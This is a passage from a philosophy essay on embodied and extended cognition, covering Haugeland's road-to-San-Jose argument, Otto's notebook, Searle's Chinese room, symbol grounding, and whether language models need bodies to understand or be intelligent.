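Beer and Williams regarded the two explanations as complementary, and their agent shows why neither is quite enough alone. Measuring information tells us only that a neuron's activity correlates with the size of the cue. The neuron could carry two bits about the cue that the agent never uses. The dynamical explanation traces how small differences in activity lead to catching or avoiding, but it can leave out what those differences are about. With both, we can say that a state inside the agent stands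 for the size of a cue that is no longer there, and that this state guides what the agent does. The state is a strong stand-in in Clark's sense, and it occurs in exactly the kind of system van Gelder recommended.

Researchers have since found something similar in neural networks built for other purposes. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The state of such a network is a long list of numbers, but it moved mostly along a single line as the network processed a review. Words like "wonderful" pushed it one way, words like "awful" the other, and neutral words left it roughly where it was. Its position on the line was a running total of the evidence, and the network's classification depended on it.

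Van Gelder would recognise the method, since it explains the network's behaviour by which states are stable and what pushes the network from one to another. But it explains how the network judges reviews only because the position on the line stands for how favourable the review has been so far. The position is continuous, like the angle of the governor's arms, and unlike that angle it lasts after its cause has gone. The network also has no body, and nothing it does affects the next word it reads.

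So the dynamical hypothesis disagrees with the symbolic theory about whether thinking consists of applying rules to discrete tokens, and much less about whether it involves representations. It also doesn't settle what the body contributes. Beer and Williams point out that a modeller can treat an agent and its surroundings as one system with a single fixed law, or as two systems that keep changing each other's inputs. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so the equations for Watt's governor don't by themselves determine whether the governor and the engine are one system or two.

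## Haugeland's road to San Jose: is the world part of the mind?

Van Gelder's equations leave open whether an engine and its governor are one system or two. Haugeland thought a principled method could answer such questions, and that it gave a surprising answer about people. He explained it in *Mind Embodied and Embedded* (1995), reprinted in his 1998 book *Having Thought*. The paper had already circulated widely for some years, and Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, thinks the phrase "embodied and embedded" probably comes from it.

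Haugeland argued against René Descartes, who treated the mind as a substance whose thoughts are complete in themselves, whatever else exists. Haugeland traced several old problems to this idea, including how the mind can affect the body and how we know that there is an outside world. Many philosophers had already replied that mind, body and world depend on one another. Haugeland thought this reply still treated them as distinct things that happen to be related. He used "intimacy" for a closer relation, in which the three intermingle so thoroughly that the divisions between them stop making sense.

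He said that little in the paper was original. He took some well-known principles for dividing systems into parts, mostly from Herbert Simon, and applied them to people.

### Where one part ends

Haugeland defined "component", "interface" and "system" in terms of one another. A component is a fairly self-contained part of a system that affects the other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions that matter are well-defined, reliable and relatively simple. A system is a fairly self-contained whole made of components that interact through interfaces.

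A stereo fits these definitions well. The amplifier affects the loudspeaker only through a cable that carries a varying voltage, so the cable is an interface, and any other speaker that accepts the same voltage could replace the first. Sawing the amplifier in half would cut through hundreds of connections with no simple description, so the halves are not components.

Simon had argued that most complex things are "nearly decomposable": interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. In a 1962 article he gave the example of a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between rooms halves every ten hours. One room has cubicles at 24 and 16 degrees, and the next has cubicles at 14 and 6. After an hour,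 the cubicles in the first room differ by only about an eighth of a degree, but the difference between the two rooms' average temperatures has fallen only from 10 degrees to 9.3. To predict how heat will pass between the rooms over the next day, we can ignore the cubicles and use one average for each room.

Haugeland described the difference in terms of bandwidth, roughly how much passes between two things in a given time. Interaction within a component has a higher bandwidth than interaction between components. His example was a university department. Its offices may be in several buildings, but its members work closely together, for instance when they meet to decide whom to hire, and then send the dean's office a short report. This pattern of interaction makes the department a component, wherever its offices are.

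The same reasoning applies to the skin. Our bodies visibly end there, and Haugeland thought this misleads us into assuming that the skin is also an important boundary for understanding intelligence.

### The ant and the fingers

Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant's path is complicated because of the beach. The ant deals with each obstacle only when it reaches it, and may itself be quite simple. Simon thought much the same was true of people.

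Haugeland pointed out that this treats the ant and the beach as separate components, but by Simon's own principles, whether they are separate depends on how they interact. If the ant registers only whether the way ahead is clear, and turns by a fixed rule when it isn't, then ant and beach meet at an interface and Simon's analysis is right. But the ant's legs may slip and catch on the sand, so that each step depends on how the surface gave way under the last one. If such details determine the path, then to understand it we should treat ant and beach as a unit. Haugeland called this the simplest case of intimacy.

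His conclusion depends on what we want to explain. A biologist who studies the ant's digestion can ignore the shape of the beach. Haugeland also didn't claim that the mind includes the liver or the intestines, and he allowed that Simon might be right about those.

On the symbolic theory, the mind decides what to do and sends the body an instruction. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, so the answers to seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one, and a message that short could easily pass through an interface. But moving a finger to the key takes much more information, because the muscles have to act differently depending on where the hand is, what the other fingers are doing and how the key resists. Haugeland thought the nerves to the fingers carry this kind of detailed information, with no simple, well-defined structure. If so, a rational mind and a physical body don't meet at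 an interface there, which by Simon's own principles counts against his picture of the mind.

A symbolic theorist can answer that the interface lies deeper in the brain. The thinking part of the brain might send the short message "type A" to another part, which works out the details with the hand. Pylyshyn's distinction between thought and functional architecture would allow this. The rich exchange of signals through the nerves shows that the hand and the parts of the brain that control it form a unit, but not that thought belongs to the same unit. To find out, we would have to know whether short commands are enough for skilled movement. Engineers can now test this with robots that a language model steers through a narrow interface.

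### Interstate 880

Haugeland then applied the idea to a journey from Berkeley to San Jose, about 45 miles away. He said that he takes Interstate 880 south and gets off where it ends. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, compare this with an imaginary traveller who has memorised every step and turn of the route. We would count the memorised route as part of what enables the traveller to get there. For Haugeland, the road does the same job, since it has all the bends in the right order and the driver meets each one when it is time to turn. He concluded that the road is just as integral to his ability as a memorised map would be.

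Haugeland's example is a reply to the objection that coupling can't explain how we deal with absent things. San Jose is out of sight for nearly the whole drive, but the driver needs no inner map of the route because somebody has built a road that leads there. Haugeland described intelligence as our ability to cope with what is absent or hidden, and thought that the meaning it relies on extends beyond representations to the whole human world. He suggested that human minds may be more closely intermingled with their surroundings than any other animal's, and that this is one of their advantages.

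But the driver still has to want to go to San Jose and know that this road leads there, and both require an inner state that stands for a distant place. Choosing the road also looks symbolic. A driver at a junction of four roads reads a sign, and the answers to two yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick one of them. So the symbolic theory suits a few moments of the journey, while Haugeland's suits the hour or so of steering.

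Even the steering may not be high-bandwidth. A lane-keeping system can hold a car on a motorway using little more than the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle of drift. By Haugeland's definition, a contact that simple is an interface. Watt's governor is a clearer case, since it and the engine affect each other continuously through one speed and one valve setting. They are tightly coupled, but the bandwidth is tiny, so by Haugeland's test they are two components of one system. Adams and Maher use "coupling" and "high-bandwidth interaction" interchangeably, which hides this difference. To show that a driver and a road are a single unit, Haugeland needs evidence that people use much more of the scene than a lane-keeping system does. They may well do so in heavy traffic or on a mountain track, but the evidence is probably hardest to find on a clear stretch of Interstate 880.

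In *Reinventing Ourselves*, Clark objected to Haugeland's definition of an interface. Computers in a network can exchange enormous amounts of data, but we still regard them as separate machines because we can easily unplug one and connect another. Clark concluded that an interface has to be reliable and well-defined but doesn't have to be narrow. His test is whether the parts can be separated there and joined to something else. The driver and the road pass this test, since the driver can take the next exit onto another road. A person's hand is much harder to replace, so the test supports Haugeland better about the fingers than about the road. It doesn't rule out that driver and road form one larger system, though, because Haugeland defines every system as consisting of components that meet at interfaces.

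### Causes and parts

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think arguments like Haugeland's commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to one. As a counterexample, they note that the nerve cells connected to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

Adams and Maher reply that Haugeland said he and the road together make up a third thing, a system for getting to San Jose, not that the road becomes part of him. Similarly, a governor's spinning weights and throttle valve are both parts of the governor, though the weights are not part of the valve. Haugeland also argued that the road serves the function of an inner map, so he did not rely on coupling alone.

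Adams and Maher also distinguish coupling from mere causal contact. Someone who writes "2 + 2 = 4" has usually worked out the answer already and uses the pencil only to record it. But when we multiply 47 by 86 on paper, we write 282 (47 × 6) and under it 376 (47 × 8), shifted one place to the left so that it counts as 3,760, then add the columns to get 4,042. The position of the digits does part of the calculating, and an explanation of how we got the answer has to mention it.

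They accuse Adams and Aizawa of a fallacy of their own, assuming that a system that is sometimes self-contained always is. An army brigade may fight alone in one battle and as part of a larger force in the next. Similarly, a traveller who has memorised the route is a self-contained navigator, but Haugeland on the interstate may not be.

This answers the charge of fallacy, but Adams and Maher admit that a real question remains. They imagine Nat, who jumps off a platform on a bungee cord. Nobody can explain how Nat's body moves without referring to the cord, or how the cord moves without referring to the body, so the two form a coupled system. But none of Nat's thinking happens in the cord. Coupling may show that body and cord are a single system without showing that the whole system thinks.

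Aizawa, in *Haugeland on Systems*, a short post on a philosophy blog, made a different objection to the definition of a system. Anatomy textbooks have a chapter on the muscular system, but most muscles, such as those that turn the eye and those in the calf, don't interact with one another at any interface. Muscles seem to form a system because they do the same kind of thing by the same kind of mechanism.

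The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski replied in the comments that two mobile phones of the same model also share a function and a mechanism, and nobody thinks they form a system. Another commenter thought the muscles, bones and tendons of one arm were a better example of a system than all the muscles in the body. Aizawa conceded that shared function and mechanism weren't enough and that scientists probably use several concepts of a system. The muscular system is therefore a weak counterexample, since Haugeland needed only the concept that applies to things that work together. Aizawa's more useful complaint was that the account defines systems by what connects to what and mostly leaves out what each part does. For the same reason, it can't distinguish Haugeland's road from Nat's cord.

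### Is a useful world enough?

Even if the driver and the road do form a single system, we could still ask whether calling it a thinking system explains anything. Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argued that the more modest idea of embedded thinking explains just as much. On this view, a thinker may rely heavily on the surroundings, but the thinking happens inside the thinker.

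Rupert gives the example of a person who wants to speak to a friend, the only other person in the room. The person could find the friend by keeping a detailed inner picture of the room and searching it for a match with a stored picture of the friend's face. It is much easier to look for whatever is moving, because in this room that can only be the friend. The surroundings simplify the problem, so a psychologist who ignored them would credit the person with far too much inner machinery. But the explanation doesn't require the room to be part of the person's mind. If both views explain the facts equally well, Rupert thinks we should keep the one that changes less of what we already believe.

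He also denied that we should include something in a mind just because we can't understand the mind without it. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. If every relevant relation created a new system, there would also be a huge number of systems, many of them very short-lived.

Haugeland has a good reply to the historical example. The economy of the 1920s influenced the invasion, but the invasion couldn't influence it, whereas the driver and the car's position on the road affect each other at every moment. His test depends on how things interact, so mere relevance isn't enough. He has less to say about short-lived systems. On his account, a new one forms whenever somebody joins a motorway and disappears when they leave it, but the driver persists. Psychologists usually want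 to know what a person can do on many different roads, so they have a reason to treat the driver as the unit of study.

Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, defends Simon more directly. He thinks Haugeland oversimplified Simon, because Simon's research always took the surroundings into account. Newell and Simon studied puzzles such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a digit. They held that the structure of the task limits how people can represent it, and they treated the blackboard people worked on as external memory.

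Yet people who face the same puzzle and the same blackboard perform differently. Someone who thinks about place value sees at once that M must be 1, since two four-digit numbers can't add up to 20,000 or more. Others try one digit after another. Miłkowski concludes that high-bandwidth interaction with the shared task can't explain these differences, which come from what people have learned. He makes the same point about bodies, since people of very different build and eyesight can play chess equally well.

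Miłkowski is right about differences between people, but Haugeland was asking how a person finds the way at all. Similarly, we might explain why one pianist plays better than another without mentioning the piano, but we can't explain how either of them produces a tune without it. Still, Miłkowski's argument shows why symbols and learned strategies seemed so important to Simon, who was trying to explain why one solver succeeds where another fails.

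Simon didn't regard the skin as the boundary of the mind either. He thought the line between the inner and outer environments was somewhat arbitrary, and he compared searching one's memory with searching the world. Haugeland used a similar comparison to include the road in the mind, while Simon used it to place memory in the outer environment, as a resource on which a small set of inner processes operates.

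### Otto's notebook and the bandwidth test

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave the best-known argument that the mind extends into the world, and they cited Haugeland's paper as similar in spirit. They argue that if we would readily call a process thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is also part of thinking when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers use the computer game Tetris as an example, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, whereas turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. They found that players often turn a shape to see whether it will fit, as well as to place it. Clark and Chalmers say that if a chip in the brain did the turning, we would call it thinking, so we should say the same when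 the computer does it.

They apply this to beliefs with the help of Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory, and a woman called Inga. Inga recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and Otto looks it up. Clark and Chalmers say that both believed it all along. They point to four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
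- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They are less sure that the last is necessary.

Adams and Maher say that these features make Otto's use of the notebook a high-bandwidth interaction. Clark and Chalmers instead grant that Inga's memory probably has a high-bandwidth link to the rest of her mind and that Otto's link to his notebook is poor by comparison, but they argue that this makes no difference. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has only a low-grade connection to the rest of her brain. Lucy retrieves the address less efficiently, but she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street.

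So the two famous examples rest on different arguments. "53rd Street" is a short string of symbols, and reading it is a clear example of narrow, well-defined contact. By Haugeland's test, Otto and his notebook are therefore two components. The notebook belongs to his mind only if its role is what counts, and someone could accept that and still hold the symbolic theory.

Clark and Chalmers do have an example that we can't dismiss using Miłkowski's method. Twin Otto is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards, but his notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street, so he walks to the wrong place. If we explain a difference by whatever varies, then the notebook explains why the two men go to different places.

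In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark noted a tension between two ways of arguing that bodies matter. Some people think the details of the human body shape the human mind, so a creature with a different body would have a different mind. Others treat the body as one means of connecting brain and world into a larger working whole, so a different body that made the same connections would do just as well. Haugeland's paper contains both ideas. His argument about the fingers relies on the particular hand, while his argument about the road relies on the road being interchangeable with a map.

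### Giving a damn

Haugeland had been developing another requirement for minds since the 1970s. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't give a damn. The remark concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. A small star on a page can refer to the Empire State Building, but only because we agree that it does. Haugeland called this kind of intentionality derivative. He called the intentionality of thoughts original, because thoughts don't seem to get their meaning from anyone else's decision.

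In his 1985 book, Haugeland first tried to explain the difference by saying that thoughts behave in ways that suit their meanings. If we write "All frogs eat insects" and "Fido is a frog" on a page, nothing happens. If we print the words on floating magnets, they may drift into amusing combinations, but probably not into anything sensible about frogs. Someone who comes to believe both sentences, though, is likely to conclude that Fido eats insects. He therefore called thoughts "semantically active". But a pocket calculator is semantically active too, and few people think its numbers mean anything to it.

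Adams and Maher fill the gap with Haugeland's later idea that a thinker has to take responsibility for getting things right. They use Otto to illustrate three levels of this responsibility. If Otto goes to 11 East 53rd Street and finds no museum, he should doubt what he wrote, phone the museum, and correct the address in his notebook to 11 West 53rd Street. If he notices that the notes he makes when drunk keep misleading him, he should also change how he takes notes. And if nothing he tries makes his methods reliable, he has to be ready to abandon his whole way of doing things.

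For the third level, they imagine that Otto develops a severe tremor and gives up the notebook because he can't read his own writing. This is a poor example, since a broken tool doesn't show that his standards were wrong. Their other example, Copernicus, is much better. He knew that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' movements accurately, but came to regard its success as accidental and gave up that whole way of explaining the heavens. A calculator that gives a wrong answer doesn't look for the cause or question whether arithmetic was the right approach.

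Adams and Maher use this to separate Otto's notebook from Nat's bungee cord. The notebook contains meaningful entries, which Otto corrects when they turn out to be wrong, whereas nothing on the cord means anything. One objection is that Otto does all the correcting. They reply that Inga's memories don't take responsibility for anything either, and we still count them as part of her mind.

However, their solution seems to leave out the road. Apart from its signs, Interstate 880 contains no words or other symbols that a driver could correct, so it looks more like the cord than the notebook. Haugeland could say that a road has meaning without representing anything, because people built it to lead somewhere and drivers use it to get there. But that meaning seems to come from the road's builders and drivers, which would make it derivative.

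Responsibility also fits awkwardly with the argument from bandwidth. Adams and Maher quote Haugeland's later statement that a responsible individual takes over responsibility "for its whole self". This assumes an individual, but the argument from bandwidth was supposed to make the boundary between an individual and the world less important. If the driver ends up in Sacramento instead of San Jose, the driver has made the mistake, not the interstate. Haugeland could reply that the boundary depends on what we want to understand. The relevant unit may be driver and road when we explain how the car stayed on course, but it is the driver when we ask who made the mistake. That seems reasonable, but it makes the claim that the world is part of the mind much less dramatic.

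It is harder to say whether caring requires a body. A thinker with no contact with the world could not discover most of its mistakes. Otto discovers his by standing in front of the wrong building, but a phone call would have done just as well, and a mathematician can abandon a cherished conjecture because of a counterexample without going anywhere. Having a body isn't enough for caring either, since a Roomba stuck under a sofa has one and there is no reason to think it minds being stuck.

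A body may still matter because it gives a creature something to lose. An animal that misjudges a jump can die, whereas a program can usually start again. This plausibly explains how caring began, but none of the three levels of responsibility involves survival. Adams and Maher compare giving up a whole way of doing things to death, but an astronomer who gives up Ptolemaic astronomy survives. If a machine without a body could hold itself to a standard, notice that it was failing and give up its methods for that reason, it would meet the requirement as Adams and Maher describe it. Haugeland's argument about the fingers gives no reason to deny this, because it concerns how people are built, and a machine might be built differently.

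## Does understanding language need a body? Action sentences and language models

Otto can correct his notebook because he knows what the address in it means. A language model may have trained on thousands of addresses, but it has never been to any of them, which is one reason many people doubt that it understands what it writes. The best-known argument for this doubt, John Searle's Chinese room, is much older than these models and concerns a man who can't read Chinese.

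### The man with the rule book

The argument appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* a few months after the journal published Pylyshyn's case that minds literally compute. Harnad, who edited the journal, recalled in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that Pylyshyn himself had secured the paper for it.

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer no without being told, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

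Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to others, and he identifies them all by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the characters he hands out the answers. With good enough rules, his answers match those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

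Searle's Chinese room argument is an example of what Haugeland called the hollow-shell strategy, since Searle grants that the room's answers may be perfect. It therefore doesn't challenge Newell and Simon's 1976 claim that symbol systems can *act* intelligently.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

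Haugeland replied to this in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he pointed out that Searle is now asking what it would be like to consciously carry out the steps that produce *another* mind. Searle would implement that mind as a processor implements a program, and nobody expects a processor to know what its program is about. In a review of *Views into the Chinese Room*, the collection containing the reply, Rapaport reports that Haugeland accused Searle of a fallacy about parts and wholes and of equivocation. The phrase "inside him" does seem to have two meanings here. The rules are inside the man because he has memorised them, but this doesn't make whatever they produce part of what he knows.

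Suppose someone asks the man in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. The philosopher David Cole noted that the answers would come from the program and wouldn't reflect the man's height, memories or opinions. So if anyone there understands Chinese, it isn't him, and his ignorance isn't evidence about whether anyone does.

I think Haugeland's reply succeeds against Searle's argument but gives no reason to believe that the room understands Chinese. Searle would also ask how the Chinese characters could mean hamburgers when everything in the room responds only to their shapes.

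Searle's own view was that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, although he allowed that some other material might have them too. Pylyshyn pointed out that this would have an odd consequence if surgeons replaced your brain cells one at a time with chips that responded exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking as you do now, but on Searle's view you might gradually stop meaning anything by it. Nobody else could notice, and it isn't clear that you could either.

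### A dictionary with no pictures

Some of Searle's critics accepted that a program alone couldn't understand anything and proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this made no difference. Some of the characters reaching the man would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know this and would just have more shapes to match. He added that the proposal gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation.

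Jerry Fodor, Pylyshyn's ally against Gibson and the connectionists, agreed with Searle that running the right program isn't sufficient for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link would fail.

In his 1990 article on symbol grounding, Harnad set out the problem without Searle's Chinese room. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would look up one string of characters, find only more strings, and never learn what any of them are about. Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to things. A child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise the first zebra it sees. The word "zebra" can get its meaning from "horse" and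 "stripes" only because the child has already connected those words to things it has seen.

Harnad thought that neural networks might learn to pick out the things symbols refer to, with symbols combining the results. His theory is a hybrid, like Pylyshyn's account of vision. It also gives him an answer to Searle's robot. A camera turns light into signals by a physical process, and the man in the room can't do that by following rules about shapes. Michael Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, rejected both Searle's argument and Harnad's demand for devices that do something other than compute, and concluded that the foundations of artificial intelligence were unchanged.

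Harnad's theory requires only that the learner have senses and some way to find out whether it has identified a horse correctly. Once it can identify horses, nothing in the theory implies that it must use its body each time it understands the word "horse", and people who lose their sight still know what zebras are.

### Opening the drawer

A bolder claim is that people use the systems that move their bodies whenever they understand a sentence about action. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak tested this claim in 2002. Participants held down a button to read a sentence, then let go and reached for another button to say whether it made sense. Some sentences described a movement towards the body, such as "Open the drawer", and others a movement away from it, such as "Close the drawer". The "yes" button was sometimes closer to the body than the "no" button and sometimes further away.

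Glenberg and Kaschak found that people responded faster when the direction of their reach matched the sentence. Reaching out might be slower than reaching back whatever the sentence, so the effect is averaged over "towards" and "away" sentences. Suppose, with invented figures, that "towards" sentences take 1,500 milliseconds when "yes" is near and 1,550 when it is far, while "away" sentences take 1,520 when it is far and 1,560 when it is near. A mismatch then slows responses by 50 milliseconds for "towards" sentences and 40 for "away" sentences, an average of 45. If reaching out is always a little slower, this raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average does not change.

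The effect became a standard example of embodied language. If understanding "Open the drawer" only meant building a structure of arbitrary symbols, there would be no obvious reason for it to help someone pull an arm back.

In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues published a replication from 18 laboratories. They had registered the method and analysis in advance, so they could not choose a favorable comparison after seeing the data. Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

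This is strong evidence against the effect, at least in the version they tested, so the 2002 result no longer supports embodied language. The evidence counts less against embodied cognition in general. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The poverty of the disembodiment of embodied cognition*, an undated reply to earlier critics, embodied cognition is a claim about where thinking occurs, namely in the whole body and sometimes in its surroundings, rather than a rival method of measuring and modelling thought. But if that claim makes no predictions about response times, experiments on response times can neither weaken nor support it.

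The failure is also compatible with bodily processes that don't speed up the arm. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues reported that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated brain areas in or near those used to move the tongue, the fingers and the feet. From brain activity alone, we can't tell whether this is part of understanding the words or happens afterwards, as when someone understands "kick" and then pictures a kick.

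Neither result bears on Harnad's claim, which requires that people's words were at some point connected with things such as horses and stripes. A person can meet this condition even if the word "drawer" causes no movement in their arm.

### What can you learn from words alone?

People born without one of the senses show how much of a word's meaning comes through talk. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to compare the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle". Those blind from birth made much the same judgements as sighted people. Harnad could fairly reply that blind people have other senses to start from, but a dictionary seems to teach more than his example suggests if the reader already knows some of the words.

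Language models are a more extreme test. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine, as well as how much people experience it through each sense and how much they use different parts of the body in dealing with it. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on motor ones. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual features.

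A defender of embodiment would expect this pattern. People rarely write down how much their experience of a hammer involves the hand, because readers already know. Training on images helped with vision in particular, which suggests that the gap comes from missing information. But people can draw on experience to rate how much they use their feet with a ladder, while a model has to estimate what people would say. A poor estimate doesn't show that the model has the wrong idea of a ladder, and a good one wouldn't show that it had experience of using one. The models Xu tested are also several generations old.

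Most current models also train on images and on feedback from tasks. During training, a model may write a program, run it and get a higher score if the program passes its tests. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on what anybody has written about it, so this feedback gives the model a kind of contact with something outside the text.

Systems without bodies can now do difficult work in mathematics and software. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and a computer checked the proofs line by line. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete about half the time, based on how long skilled people need for them. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019,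 and it has kept growing.

These results would be very hard to explain if every kind of intelligent action required a body. But mathematics is the best possible subject for a system of this sort, because a formal proof is as self-contained as a game of solitaire, and the system can get one right without any contact with the world. Software is a slightly better test, because programs have to work on actual machines. Neither is a close test of Searle's question about hamburgers.

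### Borrowed meanings

Language models learn from billions of sentences written by people who understood them, a source of meaning that the man in Searle's Chinese room lacked. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the models get round Harnad's symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

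They set this out formally by comparing two sets of statements. The first contains every statement that an ideally careful reader could get from reliable sources in answer to a person's question. The second contains the statements in the model's answer, as that person would interpret it. The model has done well if everything in the second set is also in the first. For example, if someone asks when a museum opens, and the sources support "it opens at ten" and "it is closed on Tuesdays", a model that answers only "it opens at ten" is incomplete but sound. If it adds that children get in free, and nothing in the sources supports this, the addition is a hallucination even if it is true. But if the sources are all wrong about the opening time and the model repeats their mistake, it isn't hallucinating.

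So the test measures agreement with what people have written, and it measures truth only to the extent that what they wrote is true. In their diagram, Floridi and his colleagues also draw an arrow from people directly to the world to represent experience, but no such arrow from the model.

This describes quite well a model that only answers questions from its training. It also fits Haugeland's distinction between derivative and original intentionality, since on this view the model's words have meaning only because ours do. I am less sure that it separates models from people as sharply as it is meant to. Most of us got our knowledge of the museum's opening hours, and nearly all of our knowledge of electrons, from other people. Unlike a model that only writes text, we can go and look. But a model that can run a program or query a live database also has an arrow to a small part of the world,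 and the diagram omits that arrow.

Language models' statements about themselves don't help much in deciding whether they understand language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conversation in which ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and then, when the questions turned to Searle, that it had no genuine comprehension. Both answers resemble things people have written on the subject.

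### Grounding without a body

In an address published in 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked the more general question of whether a being with no senses could think. He argued that such a "pure thinker" is possible and could, for instance, reason about mathematics. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think. His argument leaves open how much such a thinker could know about horses.

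Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend a position between Chalmers's and Harnad's. By embodiment they mean spatial presence in the physical world. Their "grounding" gives symbols consistent meanings by tying them to something outside the symbols. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
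2. Motivation requires ranking some situations above others. Symbols alone have no such ranking, so it has to come from grounding.
3. Prediction doesn't require grounding. Language models became very good at predicting text from its statistical patterns.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what happens, in surroundings with consistent rules. These can be digital.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad, which is grounding again, and a way to find better ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go did the second without bodies.
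6. So none of the four abilities requires a body, and all except prediction require grounding.

Ma and Narayanan base the first premise on a comparison of five published definitions of intelligence, and argue that an agent with the four abilities would satisfy all of them. If they are right, a single agent with all four abilities and no body would show that intelligence doesn't need a body. As an example, they describe a language model that runs on a server and can store files, write its own tools and use the internet. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it could sell, such as fixing code, tries several kinds, and does more of whatever pays best.

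The weak point of the example is its human helper. The agent does all the planning, but a person transfers the money and gets past websites that block automated visitors. An opponent could say that the agent relies on the helper's body. I don't think this matters much, since a business owner who never leaves the office also relies on other people to carry out plans, and the helper's role is mostly clerical.

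Showing that grounding is *necessary* is harder. It doesn't follow from the four abilities being enough for intelligence, because there might be another way to be intelligent. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone can't satisfy any of the five definitions, and that everything else on their list needs grounding. This argument works if the list is complete.

Chess is a bigger difficulty. A chess program ranks positions and learns from its losses, and nothing outside the game affects its play, which is why Haugeland used chess as an example of a formal system. If such a program is grounded, then grounding requires only fixed rules and a score, and Harnad's problem about what words are about remains. If it isn't grounded, then it learns and ranks positions without grounding, and premises 2 and 5 are false. Ma and Narayanan might say that a win at chess matters because people care about it,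 but the program would play the same moves if they didn't.

Some biologists and philosophers think that intelligence grows out of an organism's need to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a very hard goal in a very complicated environment, and that a hard enough goal in a complicated enough digital environment could also produce intelligence. They have no objection to the idea of an intelligent machine that doesn't care about anything. Haugeland disagreed, because he held that a system that didn't give a damn wasn't really thinking.

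They answer the complaint that digital surroundings contain too little information by pointing out that sampling can capture a continuous signal completely if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. People hear sounds up to about 20,000 vibrations a second, so a compact disc, with 44,100 samples a second, can record everything they hear. They concede that a machine may need a body to get a feel for physical things in any practical amount of time. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies, though that concession now looks unnecessary.

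### Wallis's simulated Roomba

Wallis defended the embodied approach the same year in *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026). ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what children can do with an adult's help but not yet alone. Wallis disagrees with Ma and Narayanan about what grounding is, though he isn't replying to them. He thinks the meaning of a word lies mainly in what people do with it, and only later in what it refers to.

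In one of his examples, a toddler named Amara wakes up and says "duck" to her grandfather. He assumes she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She may not have meant that, but she learns that making this noise leads to a trip to the pond. She learns later that it is the name of a bird.

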